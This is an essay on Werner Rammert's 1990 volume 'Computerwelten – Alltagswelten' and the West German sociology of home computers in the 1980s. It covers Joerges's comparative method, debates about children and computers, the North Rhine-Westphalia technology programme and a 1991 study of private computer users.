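# Werner Rammert's "Computerwelten – Alltagswelten" and the early sociology of computers in everyday life

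## West German sociology and the home computer in the 1980s

*Computerwelten – Alltagswelten* (Computer Worlds – Everyday Worlds, 1990) is a German collection of papers about computers in ordinary life. Its subtitle translates as "How does the computer change social reality?" The editor, Werner Rammert (born 1949), works in the sociology of technology, the study of how people make, use and understand technology.

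The book is of interest mainly because of Rammert's later work. Looking back in 2019, he grouped together early users who helped to shape the computer, expert systems (programs that draw conclusions from rules that developers collect from human specialists) and systems of software agents (programs that carry out a task for someone and choose some of the steps themselves). In all three cases, he asked who or what gives computing products their form.

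Rammert first worked on industrial innovation. By 1985 he was co-editing the yearbook *Technik und Gesellschaft* (Technology and Society), whose third volume included the chapter *Computer als Mythos* (1985) (Computer as Myth). He was at the Free University of Berlin when he published *Relations That Constitute Technology and Media That Make a Difference* (1999), and at the city's Technical University by 2007. His book *Technik – Handeln – Wissen* (2016) (Technology – Action – Knowledge), first published in 2007, works towards a pragmatist theory of technology, which starts from people's practical dealings with things.

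### From effects to origins and use

Sociologists were late to study technology. Rammert (2007) recounts in *Technografie trifft Theorie* (Technography Meets Theory) that they mostly left it to philosophers and engineers, and regarded it as a factor external to society, a neutral means or a surrounding condition. Until the 1970s they studied its consequences, asking whether mechanisation and automation destroyed jobs, emptied work of its content, lowered the skills it required and alienated workers. "Technology" meant machines and production plant, and they usually needed only a rough scale from tool to machine to automatic plant to classify it.

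Research of this kind leans towards technological determinism, the view that a technology has fixed effects on society, whoever makes or uses it. Researchers can lean this way without fully holding that view if they treat the machine as the cause and measure jobs or skills as the effect. Industrial sociologists who spent longer in factories found this approach hard to maintain. Companies followed different strategies with their machinery, countries embedded it in different institutions, and working *at* a machine proved different from working *with* one. By the end of this phase, the researchers had come to see technical progress as arising within society.

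In the 1980s some sociologists began to study how technologies come about. The best-known case is the bicycle, which Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker analysed in 1987. Several designs competed, including the high-wheeler and the safety bicycle, and each had its own engineers and its own public among sporting riders, everyday riders and women. The winning design was a compromise, with air-filled tyres that made it both safe and fast. Rammert concludes that it won because these groups settled their dispute, not because it was technically superior. That seems slightly too strong, because the compromise was possible only once such tyres existed. German researchers approached the subject somewhat differently. Rammert followed four product innovations inside companies and treated each as a strategic project of particular people: a maintenance-free ball bearing, an automatic ironing machine, an electronically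 controlled sorting and transport system, and a cancer drug.

The other shift was towards use, and Rammert's main example is the computer. Theorists who saw it as a large calculating machine grouped it with the machines they already knew. They expected it to bring either relief and higher output or powerlessness and alienation, as factory machines had, and they traced its influence on thinking to its yes-or-no logic. Rammert thinks they missed social meanings that may have been more important, because they had not looked closely at what people did with computers. Sherry Turkle's *The Second Self* (1984), an ethnography of American computer culture, became the model for researchers who did look. Rammert's summary of their findings is roughly that computers are what people make of them by interpreting them and building them into daily life, as far as the machines allow.

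Without the final qualification, the position would be determinism in reverse, with users free to make anything of any device. Rammert still leaves some room for technology's effects. With aggregate data or over a long period, one can speak of a typical course of computerisation in offices, provided one remembers that markets, institutions and power helped shape it.

All this comes from a participant writing some twenty years later. He arranges the field into a neat sequence with his own approach near the end, but in the 1980s the positions existed side by side.

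### Children and computers

Outside sociology, the debate was largely about young people. More and more West German teenagers had their own computers, and schools were adding courses. Lehmann (1988), in *Sozio-kulturelle Auswirkungen der individuellen Computernutzung* (Socio-Cultural Effects of Individual Computer Use), divided the debate among educators into promises and fears. He placed Seymour Papert, who wrote *Mindstorms*, on the hopeful side. Supporters argued that every pupil had to master the computer because electronics had begun to control production, administration and transport, and that working with computers trained rational thinking. Lehmann counted the educationist Hartmut von Hentig, who wrote *Das allmähliche Verschwinden der Wirklichkeit* (The Gradual Disappearance of Reality, 1984), among the fearful. These critics predicted loneliness, a poorer cultural life and a loss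 of real experience. The two sides disagreed only partly, since the promises mostly concerned thinking and the fears mostly concerned feelings and company.

Dieter Geulen, an educational researcher at the Free University of Berlin, gave the most carefully argued warning. In *Der Computer im Alltag als heimlicher Erzieher* (The Computer in Everyday Life as a Hidden Educator), Geulen (1988) did not deny that computers fascinated and stimulated children, but he asked how people would slowly change if they grew up dealing with computers in more and more of their daily exchanges. He concluded that future generations would learn to think as their computers required and would lose some of their ability to act socially.

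The argument assumes first that the language people take in while growing up shapes how they think, above all about other people. The strong version of this claim is that language fixes the basic categories of thought, and Geulen conceded that research had confirmed it only in certain areas. He relied instead on work such as George Herbert Mead's, in which a child acquires language and a sense of self by taking the position of the person it is talking to, so that a limited partner would produce a limited self. The argument also assumes that computers will always be limited partners, because human understanding draws on background knowledge that nobody can spell out completely and therefore nobody can program. A humanlike computer would also be unprofitable, since nobody would want an insurance computer that decided claims out of pity.

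From this Geulen derived three losses:

- *Meaning.* Computers need unambiguous symbols, so overtones, feelings and productive ambiguity drop out of the conversation. Users come to think that there is only one kind of knowledge, the kind that comes out of the machine.
- *Variety of action.* People ask, promise, threaten, apologise and thank. To a computer they can only give instructions.
- *Morality.* Nobody can demand honesty of a computer. Where people would see a broken norm, its user sees a fault to repair.

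He also had an answer to the cheerful reading of Turkle's interviews, in which small children wondered whether their electronic toys were alive or could cheat. He argued that the computer only brought out what the children had already learned from human beings, and that the test would be a generation that had learned less from other people.

Geulen called his conclusions hypothetical because full computerisation had not happened, and he accepted that family and friends might change the outcome. His argument depends mostly on the claim that computers are limited. A computer that could handle context and ambiguity would weaken his prediction that meaning would be lost, and probably much of his prediction that variety would be lost. His moral point is stronger, because fluent speech does not by itself make a machine responsible for anything.

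In the same issue of the journal, Lehmann reported on a survey of 600 Berlin pupils aged about 16, which he and his colleagues had carried out in autumn 1987. They compared how much and how long the pupils had used computers with 22 leisure activities and found a connection with only five. Longer use was associated with less needlework, less interest in fashion and less time in shops, and with more tinkering and more interest in political information. Computer users also read less fiction but much more about science and technology. The survey found no sign of the predicted isolation or passivity, and Lehmann concluded that the results so far justified neither the hopes nor the fears. Reviews of the mostly English-language research on thinking and knowledge had also disappointed the optimists, because the effects were modest and shrank in longer trials.

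The survey counts against the popular picture of the lonely, unimaginative computer child, but its evidence is limited. Most of the pupils had used a computer for only a year or two. Lehmann treated length of use as a partial guide to cause and effect, but teenagers who bought a computer early may already have differed from the others. He described the three declining activities as typical of girls, so a higher share of boys among long-term users could by itself explain the decline. The questionnaire also did not cover how people talk to and judge one another, which was Geulen's subject, so the survey leaves Geulen's argument largely unaffected.

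### Everyday life as a subject for sociology

Some sociologists objected to the terms of the debate. At the German sociology congress in Hamburg in 1986, speakers had described a controversy over whether technology was colonising everyday life or opening it to innovation. In Bertram, Otnes and Woesler de Panafieu (1987), *Kommentare zum Teil: Technik und Alltag* (Comments on the Section: Technology and Everyday Life), Christine Woesler de Panafieu replied that both sides treated technology as what determines change, and so unintentionally supported technocrats. She thought the supply of small computers had run ahead of demand, since industry was already producing them worldwide while their uses at home remained unclear. Whether households adopted them would depend on changes already under way there, especially in the division of labour between women and men. Hans Bertram, drawing on a historical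 paper on laundry, made the related point that what a household does with a machine depends much more on how it organises its work than on owning the machine.

Bernward Joerges, another speaker in the section, saw more outside pressure on households. In an essay subtitled "Die Rationalisierung geht weiter" (Rationalisation Continues), he argued that the core systems of industry produce and drive the mechanisation of everyday life, and that industrial principles of action necessarily overlay domestic ones. His account is not quite deterministic, because people carry these principles home themselves, more or less voluntarily, but it leaves households much less freedom than Woesler de Panafieu gave them.

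Joerges then edited *Technik im Alltag* (1988) (Technology in Everyday Life), a volume of six chapters and an introduction. Four of its contributors, Joerges, Karl H. Hörning, Peter Weingart and Rammert, also appear in the everyday-life part of the congress volume, Lutz (1986), *Technik und sozialer Wandel* (Technology and Social Change). Judging by its chapter titles, which refer to devices and everyday action, the contradictions of the everyday, and technology and culture, the book was an attempt to find concepts. The computer is not mentioned in any of the titles. Rammert's chapter, the last, is "Technisierung im Alltag" (Mechanisation in Everyday Life). Its subtitle refers to "pieces of theory" for a special sociological perspective, which suggests a theoretical essay rather than a field study.

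Fieldwork was going on at the same time. In *Technik in Alltag und Arbeit* (Technology in Everyday Life and Work, 1989), a research association founded in 1985 presented studies of young computer fans, how children dealt with technology, and family use, all from the perspective of the people and institutions involved. In a later survey of the German field, *In the Middle of Things*, Schubert (2011) counts the sociology of everyday devices as one of three main strands.

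### The state programme and the Bielefeld workshop

Regional politics led to the 1990 book. North Rhine-Westphalia, which contains the Ruhr, was losing its coal and steel industry. In June 1984 its premier, Johannes Rau, announced a programme called "Mensch und Technik – Sozialverträgliche Technikgestaltung" (People and Technology – Socially Compatible Technology Design). Martinsen and Melchior (1992), in *Landnahme* (Claiming Land), evaluated the programme from outside, at an institute in Vienna. Von Alemann and Simonis (1993), in *Democratization of the Worlds of Life and Work*, describe it from inside and date the launch to 1985, when the ministry of labour awarded the first six projects. Both accounts give a budget of about DM 60 million over four years, 15 per cent of a larger technology initiative. More than 1,000 outline proposals arrived in 1985 alone. About 110 became projects, averaging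 roughly DM 450,000 each.

The programme's premise came from the new sociology of technology. If technologies result from a social process in which some people have far more say than others, a government can try to strengthen the rest. The programme paid for information, training, advice and experiments in which researchers worked with firms, town administrations or associations. It concentrated on information and communication technologies. The planners deliberately left the definition of "socially compatible" to the people affected. Less idealistically, the government also wanted the population to be readier for technical change.

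Everyday life, meaning leisure, family and social communication, was one of the programme's five problem areas, but most of the effort went into work and employment. Martinsen and Melchior report that the second phase moved further in that direction. They also found that the wide range of topics had made it hard for the public to see the programme's purpose, that politicians wanted results years before the researchers had any, and that networks between researchers and firms tended to be fragile and tied to single projects.

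The workshop "Computerwelten – Alltagswelten" took place on 22 and 23 January 1988 at Bielefeld University's Zentrum für interdisziplinäre Forschung (Centre for Interdisciplinary Research). Rammert's 240-page volume followed two years later as number 7 in the programme's series of materials and reports. Joerges contributed the paper *Computer und andere Dinge* (Computers and Other Things, 1990), subtitled "Anstiftung zu soziologischen Vergleichen" (Incitement to Sociological Comparisons).

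## The 1990 book and its arguments

The leading question of Rammert's volume is whether the computer changes people's attitude to the world, their worldview and their cultural identity. Each of these changes would need its own kind of evidence. Researchers can ask about attitudes in interviews, but a change in cultural identity would probably show only in a comparison of generations or countries.

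The contributors included Rammert, Bernward Joerges and the computer scientist Wolfgang Coy. Rammert's introduction fills pages 13 to 26, and its title translates as "Computer Worlds – Everyday Worlds: From Contrasting to Varying a Theme". Judging only by the title, Rammert may have planned to stop treating the two worlds as opposites, but the title is not enough to reconstruct his argument. Augsburger (1992) reviewed the volume in a four-page piece, *Rammert, Werner, Computerwelten*, in the journal *Soziologische Revue* (Sociological Review).

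The openly available version of Joerges's chapter is from his 1996 book *Technik – Körper der Gesellschaft* (Technology – Body of Society). He cites works from 1992 in it, so he must have revised the chapter after the 1990 volume came out, and he may have added some of its points then.

### Ideas about things, and the things themselves

Joerges set the leading question aside as too large. He first wanted to know how a sociologist could find out anything about computers, and what was new about them compared with older devices. To address these questions, he drew a square with computer worlds and everyday worlds at the top corners. He wrote "other worlds of things" under computer worlds and "other worlds" under everyday worlds, such as the jobs in which people operate factory or office systems, or the large technical infrastructures.

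He meant the square to make researchers who notice something odd about home computer users check whether the owners of other devices do it too. He also meant it to make them look at what computers do in workplaces and large organisations if they want to draw conclusions about society from home use.

Joerges draws theoretical support from Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology. Durkheim wrote that people cannot live among things without forming ideas about them, and that they then act on these ideas. Because ideas are closer to hand than realities, sociologists are tempted to study the ideas instead, which leads to what Durkheim called ideological analysis. By "things" Durkheim mostly meant social structures, but Joerges points out that he expressly included material objects. At the end of the chapter, Joerges rewrites Durkheim's passage with "computers" in place of "things", turning it into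 a criticism of his own colleagues. He grants that computers are what people see in them, but adds that sociologists should also see what the machines really do.

Joerges's main illustration came from his own family. His son, J.J., got his first computer as a kit, a circuit board with components and no case. To do anything useful with it, J.J. had to connect a cassette recorder for storage, an old black-and-white television as the screen and a discarded teleprinter as the printer, and to program in machine language. According to Joerges, J.J. never picked up the common idea that something immaterial goes on inside a computer. The journalist Dieter E. Zimmer had expressed that idea in 1988, writing that text on a PC seems to be written already and yet not to have left the head. Joerges replied that every character in the machine corresponds to a definite electromagnetic state, and that writing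 had not always been permanent before the computer either, since people had long written on slates.

Joerges concluded that sociologists would learn a lot by working from the inside of the machine outwards. This advice is useful against mystification, but J.J. is an unusual case. Joerges places the kit in the early days of home computing, and people who bought finished machines encountered them from the outside, as Zimmer did. For a sociology of everyday life, the view from outside may be more important, even where it is technically wrong.

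### Three filters

Hardly anyone had compared computers empirically with other technologies. Joerges proposed that, until such comparisons were made, sociologists should apply conceptual filters to their findings to avoid attributing effects to the computer that other objects would also have had.

Joerges began with qualities that computers share with all objects. People can use almost any object as a fetish, a mascot, a fashion item or a badge that sets them apart from others, and they can take it as a symbol of oppression or of freedom. If the object is new and unfamiliar, they may also find it magical or threatening. How engineers built it hardly matters for any of this. Joerges therefore saw little sense in asking how such qualities influence users, because the users supply them. He also predicted from this that the more sociologists concentrate on symbolic meanings, the more variety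 they will find in how people take up computers, as long as the people differ enough to begin with.

Joerges then describes the features that computers share with all machines. A machine carries out steps in a longer chain of human action, and he counts software as part of the machine. To illustrate this, he describes how the tax office treated one of the computers on which he wrote the chapter. The computer qualified for an investment subsidy, but its operating system, which came on a disk, did not, because officials classed it as an "immaterial" asset. In another version of the computer, the same operating system was on a chip, and the tax office subsidised it as a "material" asset. Joerges adds that a device works only if its engineers' knowledge is valid, and that laypeople's beliefs about whether it is alive do not affect it.

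Computers are distinctive in carrying out formal operations, which means they can combine symbols regardless of what the symbols mean. Since almost every human action involves some combining, people can apply computers to almost anything, including work, games, science, art and the control of other people. Joerges compares them with clocks, which help people reorganise time, and books, which help people reorganise knowledge. A computer can do the job of either, but it does not necessarily take on what clocks and books symbolise.

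Joerges comes closest to technological determinism here. Someone who wants a computer only as a status symbol can treat it however they like, but someone who wants to compute with it needs particular skills and routines. He expects these to be much the same for users of every personality and background, although people would still differ in their chances of acquiring the skills and in the consequences for them.

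Writing on a PC, a recurring example in the chapter, shows how the filters would work together. Suppose a writer buys an elegant portable computer, feels slightly in awe of it and shows it to colleagues. An expensive fountain pen could give the same pleasure, so none of this is evidence about computers. The writer also presses keys instead of forming letters by hand, but typewriters had brought that change long before. Only a computer can run a program that moves a paragraph, replaces a name throughout the text or renumbers the notes, whatever the text is about, and then also do the household accounts. If the writer starts to revise constantly instead of planning a draft, the cause would have to lie in these capabilities.

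The separation is not entirely clean, because people may find a new device magical because of what it does. The writer's awe could come from watching the computer rearrange paragraphs, in which case it would be partly about computers. Still, the filters help sort the arguments of the 1980s. Geulen's warning about children's language passes them fairly well, since he derived it from the unambiguous symbols that computers needed, but much of the talk about the computer's fascination does not pass.

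### Turkle, Bolter and the self as a calculating machine

The strongest claims about the computer and the self appeared in two American books published in 1984. As Joerges summarises them, J. David Bolter wrote in *Turing's Man* that people had become "Turing's men", after the mathematician Alan Turing, and Sherry Turkle thought that an obsession with the self as a calculating machine had replaced sexual obsessions. If either was right, the volume's leading question would have to be answered yes.

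Joerges objected that many of their contemporaries would not recognise themselves in such pictures. His more serious objection was that Turkle had interpreted the computer with the help of Freud but had not compared it with other puzzling objects, such as modern medical equipment in developing countries or even unexplored caves. If she had, he argued, she would probably have reached less sweeping conclusions about the computer's power to change its users' identity.

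The demand for a comparison is fair, because without a second puzzling object nobody can tell how much of people's fascination was due to the computer and how much to its novelty. But caves and medical equipment are poor choices, because people hardly use them to explain their own minds, which was the point of the phrase about the self as a calculating machine. The clock would be a better test, since philosophers once described animals and the whole universe as clockwork. This example partly supports Joerges, because the computer was not the first machine to serve as such a model, but it also supports Turkle, because the clockwork picture spread far beyond the people who built or owned clocks.

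The complaint that people would not recognise themselves is weaker, because a person's idea of the mind can change without their noticing. Joerges's own account even gives a reason to expect the computer to be special in this respect, since he thinks its operations form part of nearly everything people do. So he showed that Turkle's and Bolter's claims were unproven, but not that they were false.

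### Similar users, different devices

Joerges turned the argument into a rule for research. To find out which effects are due to the computer, sociologists should choose users and settings that are as alike as possible and vary the device. He also proposed judging the quality of studies in the field by this standard.

For the writing example, this would mean giving typewriters to some writers and various kinds of computer to others of similar age, training and occupation. Lehmann's survey, by contrast, compared Berlin pupils who differed in much more than their use of computers.

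Under this rule, a study of very similar users can pick up changes in how they work, but it cannot show whether other people would have reacted the same way. It is also hard to see how the rule could apply to cultural identity, because a culture that has taken up computers leaves no comparable group without them. The design therefore suits the immediate consequences of use much better than the volume's leading question.

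Joerges also raised the problem of the level of description. In a study of a computer game, he noted, it makes little sense to describe the machine's operations in machine language unless one also describes the players at the level of their physiology. Sociologists usually want to describe the players' actions, but they had no vocabulary for describing the machine at that level, so they tended to rely on what their interviewees imagined was going on inside it. Joerges did not think that one set of concepts could cover everything. He expected causal explanations to work for actions close to the machine and recommended interpretation for matters further away from it. He said researchers would have to put up with the considerable "semantic tensions" this causes, borrowing the phrase from Coy's contribution to the volume.

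Joerges's comparison with amateur radio sketches the kind of study he had in mind. Radio amateurs were about as numerous as home computer users at the time, spent similar amounts of time and money, and were nearly all men. Some kept at it around the clock. Yet people spoke of addiction among hackers but not, or not in the same sense, among radio amateurs, though Joerges supposes that the radio amateurs' wives did.

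Joerges found that the two hobbies differed mainly in the institutions and services around them. Amateur radio had existed for decades, with clear regulations, stable clubs and a worldwide community, and its members trusted these arrangements. Home computing had grown haphazardly. Suppliers and services were patchy, semi-professional substitutes filled the gaps, and users had to do much of the supporting work themselves, which limited what they could do and made disappointment likely. Some of the effects that observers attributed to the computer may therefore have come from the hobby being young and badly organised. Joerges gives no figures, so this remains a hypothesis, but a researcher could have tested it by following computer clubs as they matured.

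### Implants, actors and neurocomputers

Most studies of computers in everyday life dealt with the small desktop machine, which Joerges thought untypical. People experience a small computer as a tool or as something that faces them, whereas large systems form part of power stations, banks, stock exchanges, factories and police forces. Manufacturers also build computers into other devices, where users do not see them. Joerges suggested thinking of computers as implants and transplants, and warned against drawing conclusions about "the computer and society" from the home computer.

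This led Joerges to suggest instead that computers might change everyday life mostly by filling it with other things, even if few people ever kept one at home. He cited an estimate by Norman MacRae, an editor of the *Economist*, that the world had produced seven times as many goods in the forty years after the Second World War as in all of earlier history. A middle-class household had contained a few hundred objects a century earlier and now contained tens of thousands. Expanding this supply further would require computers, and so would running still larger infrastructures. Joerges also suspected that familiarity with small computers would help make people accept the larger and possibly risky systems behind them.

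Some sociologists had begun to describe computers as "actors", "persons" or members of a language community. Joerges found this unconvincing, because most computers work in places where nobody encounters them as an opponent or a partner. His argument shows that "actor" is a bad general term for computers, but it does not rule out that some computers take part in action, a view Rammert later developed.

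Joerges was also reluctant to build a sociology on terms such as "software", "hardware" or "algorithm", because they might suit only one generation of machines. Engineers were already developing neurocomputers, which were modelled on nerve cells and had no programs in the usual sense. He thought their performance was better described as emergent, meaning that it could not be traced back to elementary events. He found it ironic that these machines imitated some human abilities better than the conventional computers that critics accused of reducing thought to algorithms.

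The neural networks of 2025 and 2026 largely support his view of programs. Nobody writes the rules a language model uses to answer a question. Training on huge numbers of examples sets the strengths of its internal connections, and researchers have to study the finished network to find out how it reaches an answer. But these networks run on digital chips, and ordinary programs train and operate them, so the old terms still have some use. Calling something "emergent" also does little to explain it.

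Joerges's description of the computer as a machine for formal operations now needs more care. A language model still consists of arithmetic done without regard to meaning, but describing it that way doesn't help explain a conversation in which the model responds to an ambiguity or a hint. His own advice to describe the user and the machine at the same level applies here. Companies do build such models as implants into search engines, telephones and office software, often without users paying much attention to them. But people also talk to chatbots and hand tasks to software agents, so the computer that faces its user is far less of a special case than he thought.

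### The worldviews of computing teachers

Joerges's central questions included how technologies that first arouse great hopes and fears become routine. A decade later, *Computer und Weltbild* (Computer and Worldview; Berger, 2001) offered some evidence in a study of what computing meant to its teachers in German schools. Berger had written on teachers' computer worldviews for Törner's *Current State of Research on Mathematical Beliefs II* (1996), so at least part of the research probably predates widespread internet use.

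Westermayer (2003) describes Berger's method in a long review, *Peter Berger (2001). Computer und Weltbild*. Berger interviewed 28 computing teachers on video for one to two hours each, and chose them to differ in sex, type of school, training and experience. Before the main interviews, the teachers filled in a questionnaire meant to get them thinking. They rated three statements, once for the present and once, from memory, for when they had begun teaching the subject: that the computer is creative and motivating, that it is a necessary evil, and that it is a means to an end.

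Most of the teachers had started close to "creative and motivating" and had moved, some further than others, towards "means to an end". In the interviews they spoke of joy, fascination and euphoria when they recalled their beginnings. Most kept some of this enthusiasm but tended to play it down, and Berger thought this was because they knew of the public debate about the dangers of computers. A few early enthusiasts were now rather frustrated that computers had become ordinary. The teachers' views of how computers affected society ranged from fascination to fear, and some expressed both. They regarded the algorithm as the central idea of their subject, and the computer mattered more to them in private life than in their teaching or in the discipline.

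This fits Joerges's suspicion that much of the computer's magic came from its novelty, and his point that people's images of a device depend on public debate as well as on the device itself. Berger's study is a weak test of the volume's leading question, because Berger asked what place the computer had in the teachers' view of the world and had no comparison group to show that the computer had changed that view. The teachers were also recalling their earlier attitudes, and people may exaggerate how excited they once were. Westermayer also found that Berger's elaborate model of worldviews, which takes up about a third of the book, had little to do with the results, and that the most important findings seemed to rest more on the questionnaire than on the interviews.

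One result comes closer to the design Joerges wanted. Many of the teachers also taught mathematics, and Westermayer reports that they described their mathematics lessons as teacher-centred, narrow and dogmatic, but their computing lessons as cooperative, creative and open. Because the same people taught both subjects, differences in personality cannot explain the contrast. The computer may not explain it either. Computing was a young, optional subject, and the teachers had adopted project work and teamwork from professional software development, so they might have taught another new subject just as freely.

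## The 1991 study of private computer users

A year after the edited volume, Rammert, Böhm, Olscha and Wehner published *Vom Umgang mit Computern im Alltag* (On Dealing with Computers in Everyday Life, 1991), a field study of what adults did with computers outside their jobs. The research belonged to the same state programme as the volume. The book's subtitle translates as "Case Studies on the Cultivation of a New Technology". Cultivation (Kultivierung) is Rammert's word for the way people give a new technology meaning and fit it into their habits.

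The publisher's description opens with the view that Rammert later gave as his summary of such research: computers are what we make of them.

Other projects at the time mostly dealt with boys and young men. Rammert and his colleagues chose women and men, younger and older, from all social classes, so that their cases would contrast. This nearly reverses Joerges's rule of keeping the users alike and varying the device. A contrasting sample can reveal the range of things people do with a computer, but it can't show how common each of them is or whether the same people would have treated a video recorder differently.

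Stefan Lebert, who later wrote a doctoral thesis on social stratification and PC use, reports that the researchers also divided competent computer users into programmers, application users, hardware experts and system experts, so someone could count as competent without ever writing a program.

### Three arenas

In a lecture published in 2019, Rammert recalled that in the 1980s no sensible use for the PC at home had yet emerged, and manufacturers had not prescribed one. His team therefore also looked beyond the home. At the level of society, they distinguished three arenas, meaning fields of public conflict where organised groups settle how a technology may be used.

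In the technical and economic arena, manufacturers had to persuade households that a computer was useful and worth its price, although neither side quite knew what it was for. In the social and cultural arena, which the 1991 chapter heading describes as a parade of "ideas and idols", people argued about whether home computing made sense at all. Some proposed creative uses, and others criticised the myth surrounding the computer. The political and legal arena concerned criminalisation and democratisation, including whether hacking was a crime and which ways of using computers helped or endangered democracy.

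Rammert later matched a form of power to each arena: power in the market, power over public discourse and power to mobilise people politically.

The arenas make it clearer who the "we" in "computers are what we make of them" might be. If the public admires a teenager's ingenuity in exploring someone else's computer over a telephone line, the hobby will develop differently than if a court punishes it. Joerges had suspected that some supposed effects of the computer came from the patchy institutions around it. Such institutions would form in the arenas, so researchers can examine his suspicion there. The arenas also show that a single household decides little, since it can refuse to buy a computer but can influence the law or public debate mainly through organisations.

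### A pigeon club, a band and two associations

Between society and the individual, the team studied four groups that had started to use computers. The chapter headings of 1991 and Rammert's recollection of 2019 differ in tone:

| Group | Chapter heading, 1991 | Rammert's recollection, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-help association from the alternative movement | "Political debate and conventional use" | The group used the computer to organise its initiative |
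| Pigeon-racing club | "The speeding up of calculation and the thinning out of the community" | Members recorded flight times and worked on improving performance |
| Music band | "Commercialisation of a hobby and the simulation of playing together" | Members practised alone and then joined their parts into a piece |
| Initiative critical of medicine | "Networking of a social movement without politicisation of the public?" | A feminist group used the PC to build up a social movement |

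The pigeon club is the clearest example of one change bringing both a gain and a loss. Racing pigeons fly home to lofts at different distances, so a club has to calculate each bird's speed to find the winner. A computer does this quickly, but if members used to sit together over the results, it also removes a reason to meet. This is only a guess at what caused "the thinning out of the community", but it would also fit the band, whose members no longer had to be in the same room to rehearse.

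In 2019 Rammert told these stories mainly to show how inventive users were. He compared the pigeon club with today's self-tracking and the band with techno music, and said users had largely invented such uses themselves, before manufacturers knew of them. He did not mention the thinned-out community or the doubt about whether the medical initiative had politicised anyone.

This doesn't necessarily mean he had changed his mind. The lecture was about who shapes the products of computing, and the pigeon club matters there because its members found a use nobody had planned. The 1991 study belonged to a programme on socially compatible technology, so it had to examine how the new use affected the club. Both accounts can be true, and the heading of the chapter's comparison combines them by pairing the groups' freedom to shape their own use of the computer with their responsibility for the consequences.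 Still, a reader who knows only the later lecture would get too positive a picture. The word "conventional" in the self-help association's heading is also a reason for caution, because it suggests that a group with unusual politics may still use a computer in the usual way.

### Individual users, women and men

Among individual users, the researchers looked for different patterns of appropriating the computer. Lebert lists the four types they found: the computer as a medium that forms a lifestyle, as a resource for gaining qualifications (with three subgroups), as a passion, and as an intellectual challenge.

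Rammert later described the users more colourfully. His "lifestylists" bought slim black equipment with matching headphones. Ambitious users taught themselves PC skills to use at work. "Glass bead players", named after Hermann Hesse's novel about an elaborate intellectual game, enjoyed the mental challenge. Tinkerers kept fitting new parts and tuning the machine, and presumably belong to the type with a passion for computers.

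Rammert used these types to challenge the common belief that computer users were all pale, spotty young men with machine-like characters. A few clear exceptions are enough to refute that belief, so a sample of contrasting users can do it. Such a sample is weaker evidence that private users in general were inventive.

*Computerkulturen* (Computer Cultures), by Eckert, Vogelgesang and Wetzstein, offers some evidence against that point. It contrasts enthusiasts such as hackers, programmers and players with conventional users. The enthusiasts mostly taught themselves. One 20-year-old programmer had bought a machine-language module for his VC-20 home computer without knowing what to do with it. He typed in the example printed on the packaging, then tried out commands and wrote down what each one did. Conventional users kept to standard programs. They wanted using the computer to become routine,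 and menus and mouse control quickly made it so. Eckert and colleagues had found this in an earlier study and thought newer research, including Rammert's, confirmed it.

The inventive users were probably a minority, at least among individuals, so the range of uses in the 1991 study is weak evidence of how a typical owner used a computer day to day. These users still matter to Rammert's argument, because others can copy a new use once someone has found it.

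Lebert instead objects that researchers based typologies of this kind mostly on what people did with the computer and paid much less attention to social characteristics other than gender. In a study that covered all classes, it would be especially interesting to know whether the people who used the computer to gain qualifications had less schooling than the glass bead players.

The study devoted a chapter to gender and whether the computer was a male domain. Its headings suggest that women and men differed slightly in why they bought a computer and how they used it, but otherwise treated it the same way. This counts against the idea that women have a fundamentally different relationship to computers, but women and men who used computers could behave similarly even if far fewer women became users. Joerges described home computer users as nearly all men, and the women who took up the computer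 anyway may have differed from women who did not.

### Risks that people stop noticing

The last chapter of the 1991 study covers problems and what politicians should do about them. Its headings list four problems: entering the computer world under pressure to adapt, fitting computer use in with everyday communication, confusing technical functions with social ones, and treating risks as normal.

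Someone who learns word processing because they fear for their job has not chosen the computer in the way a lifestylist has, which is hard to reconcile with the emphasis on free cultivation. Lebert's overview includes a 1990 typology by Pflüger with a category for such people, the "forced" user. The 1991 typology has no such type, though some of the people who used the computer to gain qualifications may have felt forced.

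The pigeon club illustrates what confusing technical with social functions could mean. Suppose the members regard their meeting as a way of calculating results. A program then seems to replace it completely, and they notice only later that the meeting had also kept the club together. Nobody will find a fault in the computer, because it has performed its technical function well.

Normalisation is harder to study, because people who have got used to a risk are unlikely to mention it in an interview. Cultivation could contribute to it, since the better people fit a machine into their habits, the less reason they have to think about it. The users in Eckert's research who wanted their computers to become routine would have regarded that as success. A researcher would have to return to the same people over several years to see whether their worries had disappeared because the danger had gone or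 because they had got used to it.

### Makers who configure their users

The British sociologist Steve Woolgar came to a less flattering view of users at about the same time. He worked inside a company developing a new range of computers and watched how its staff imagined and tested the people who would buy them. In 1990 he called this "configuring the user", meaning that makers define who the user is likely to be and limit what that person is likely to do. They decide which parts users can reach, what users need to know and which actions are easy.

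Rammert accepts the finding, and in 2019 he put it next to his own. He answers mainly that users shape a technology most while it is new and nobody has settled what it is for. Later, habits, institutions and technical standards harden, and an individual can change less and less. People can still act through the arenas or social movements, and they have the best chance if they can demonstrate a working alternative.

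This is plausible but incomplete. The company Woolgar studied configured its users before its first machine was on sale, so the early phase was not free of the makers' influence. The two findings fit together better if we separate the machine from its purposes. The maker of a PC fixes the keyboard, the case and much of the software, but a club can still decide, within these limits, to use it for timing pigeons.

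Rammert sometimes claims more than this. In 1999 he wrote that every style of using the computer, from hacking to painting, reshapes the technology, and in 2019 he said that manufacturers had taken up ideas from users. The evidence from the four groups shows that people reshaped their own activities with computers, but showing that they reshaped the computer itself would require tracing an idea from a club or a band to a manufacturer's design.

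Employers are users too, and they can find unplanned uses for computers to their workers' disadvantage. Rammert mentions the first electronic cash registers from Nixdorf, a West German computer company. The developers wanted to rationalise billing and ordering in shops, and they did not realise that shop owners could use the same data to check cashiers' performance and mistakes.

### Talking to the machine

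Some uses arise because people respond to a computer as if it were a person. The classic case is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by picking a word out of the user's sentence and building it into the next question. Weizenbaum realised that people might treat the program as a person when his secretary began to use it in earnest.

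Rammert thinks that three things shaped how the program was used: the developer supplied it, the secretary unintentionally turned it into something like therapy, and its output was displayed as written sentences. He adds that people who read an answer on a screen automatically assume that a person is behind it. The secretary is a poor example of that, because she knew it was a program. Weizenbaum recounted in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that she had watched him work on it for months, yet asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

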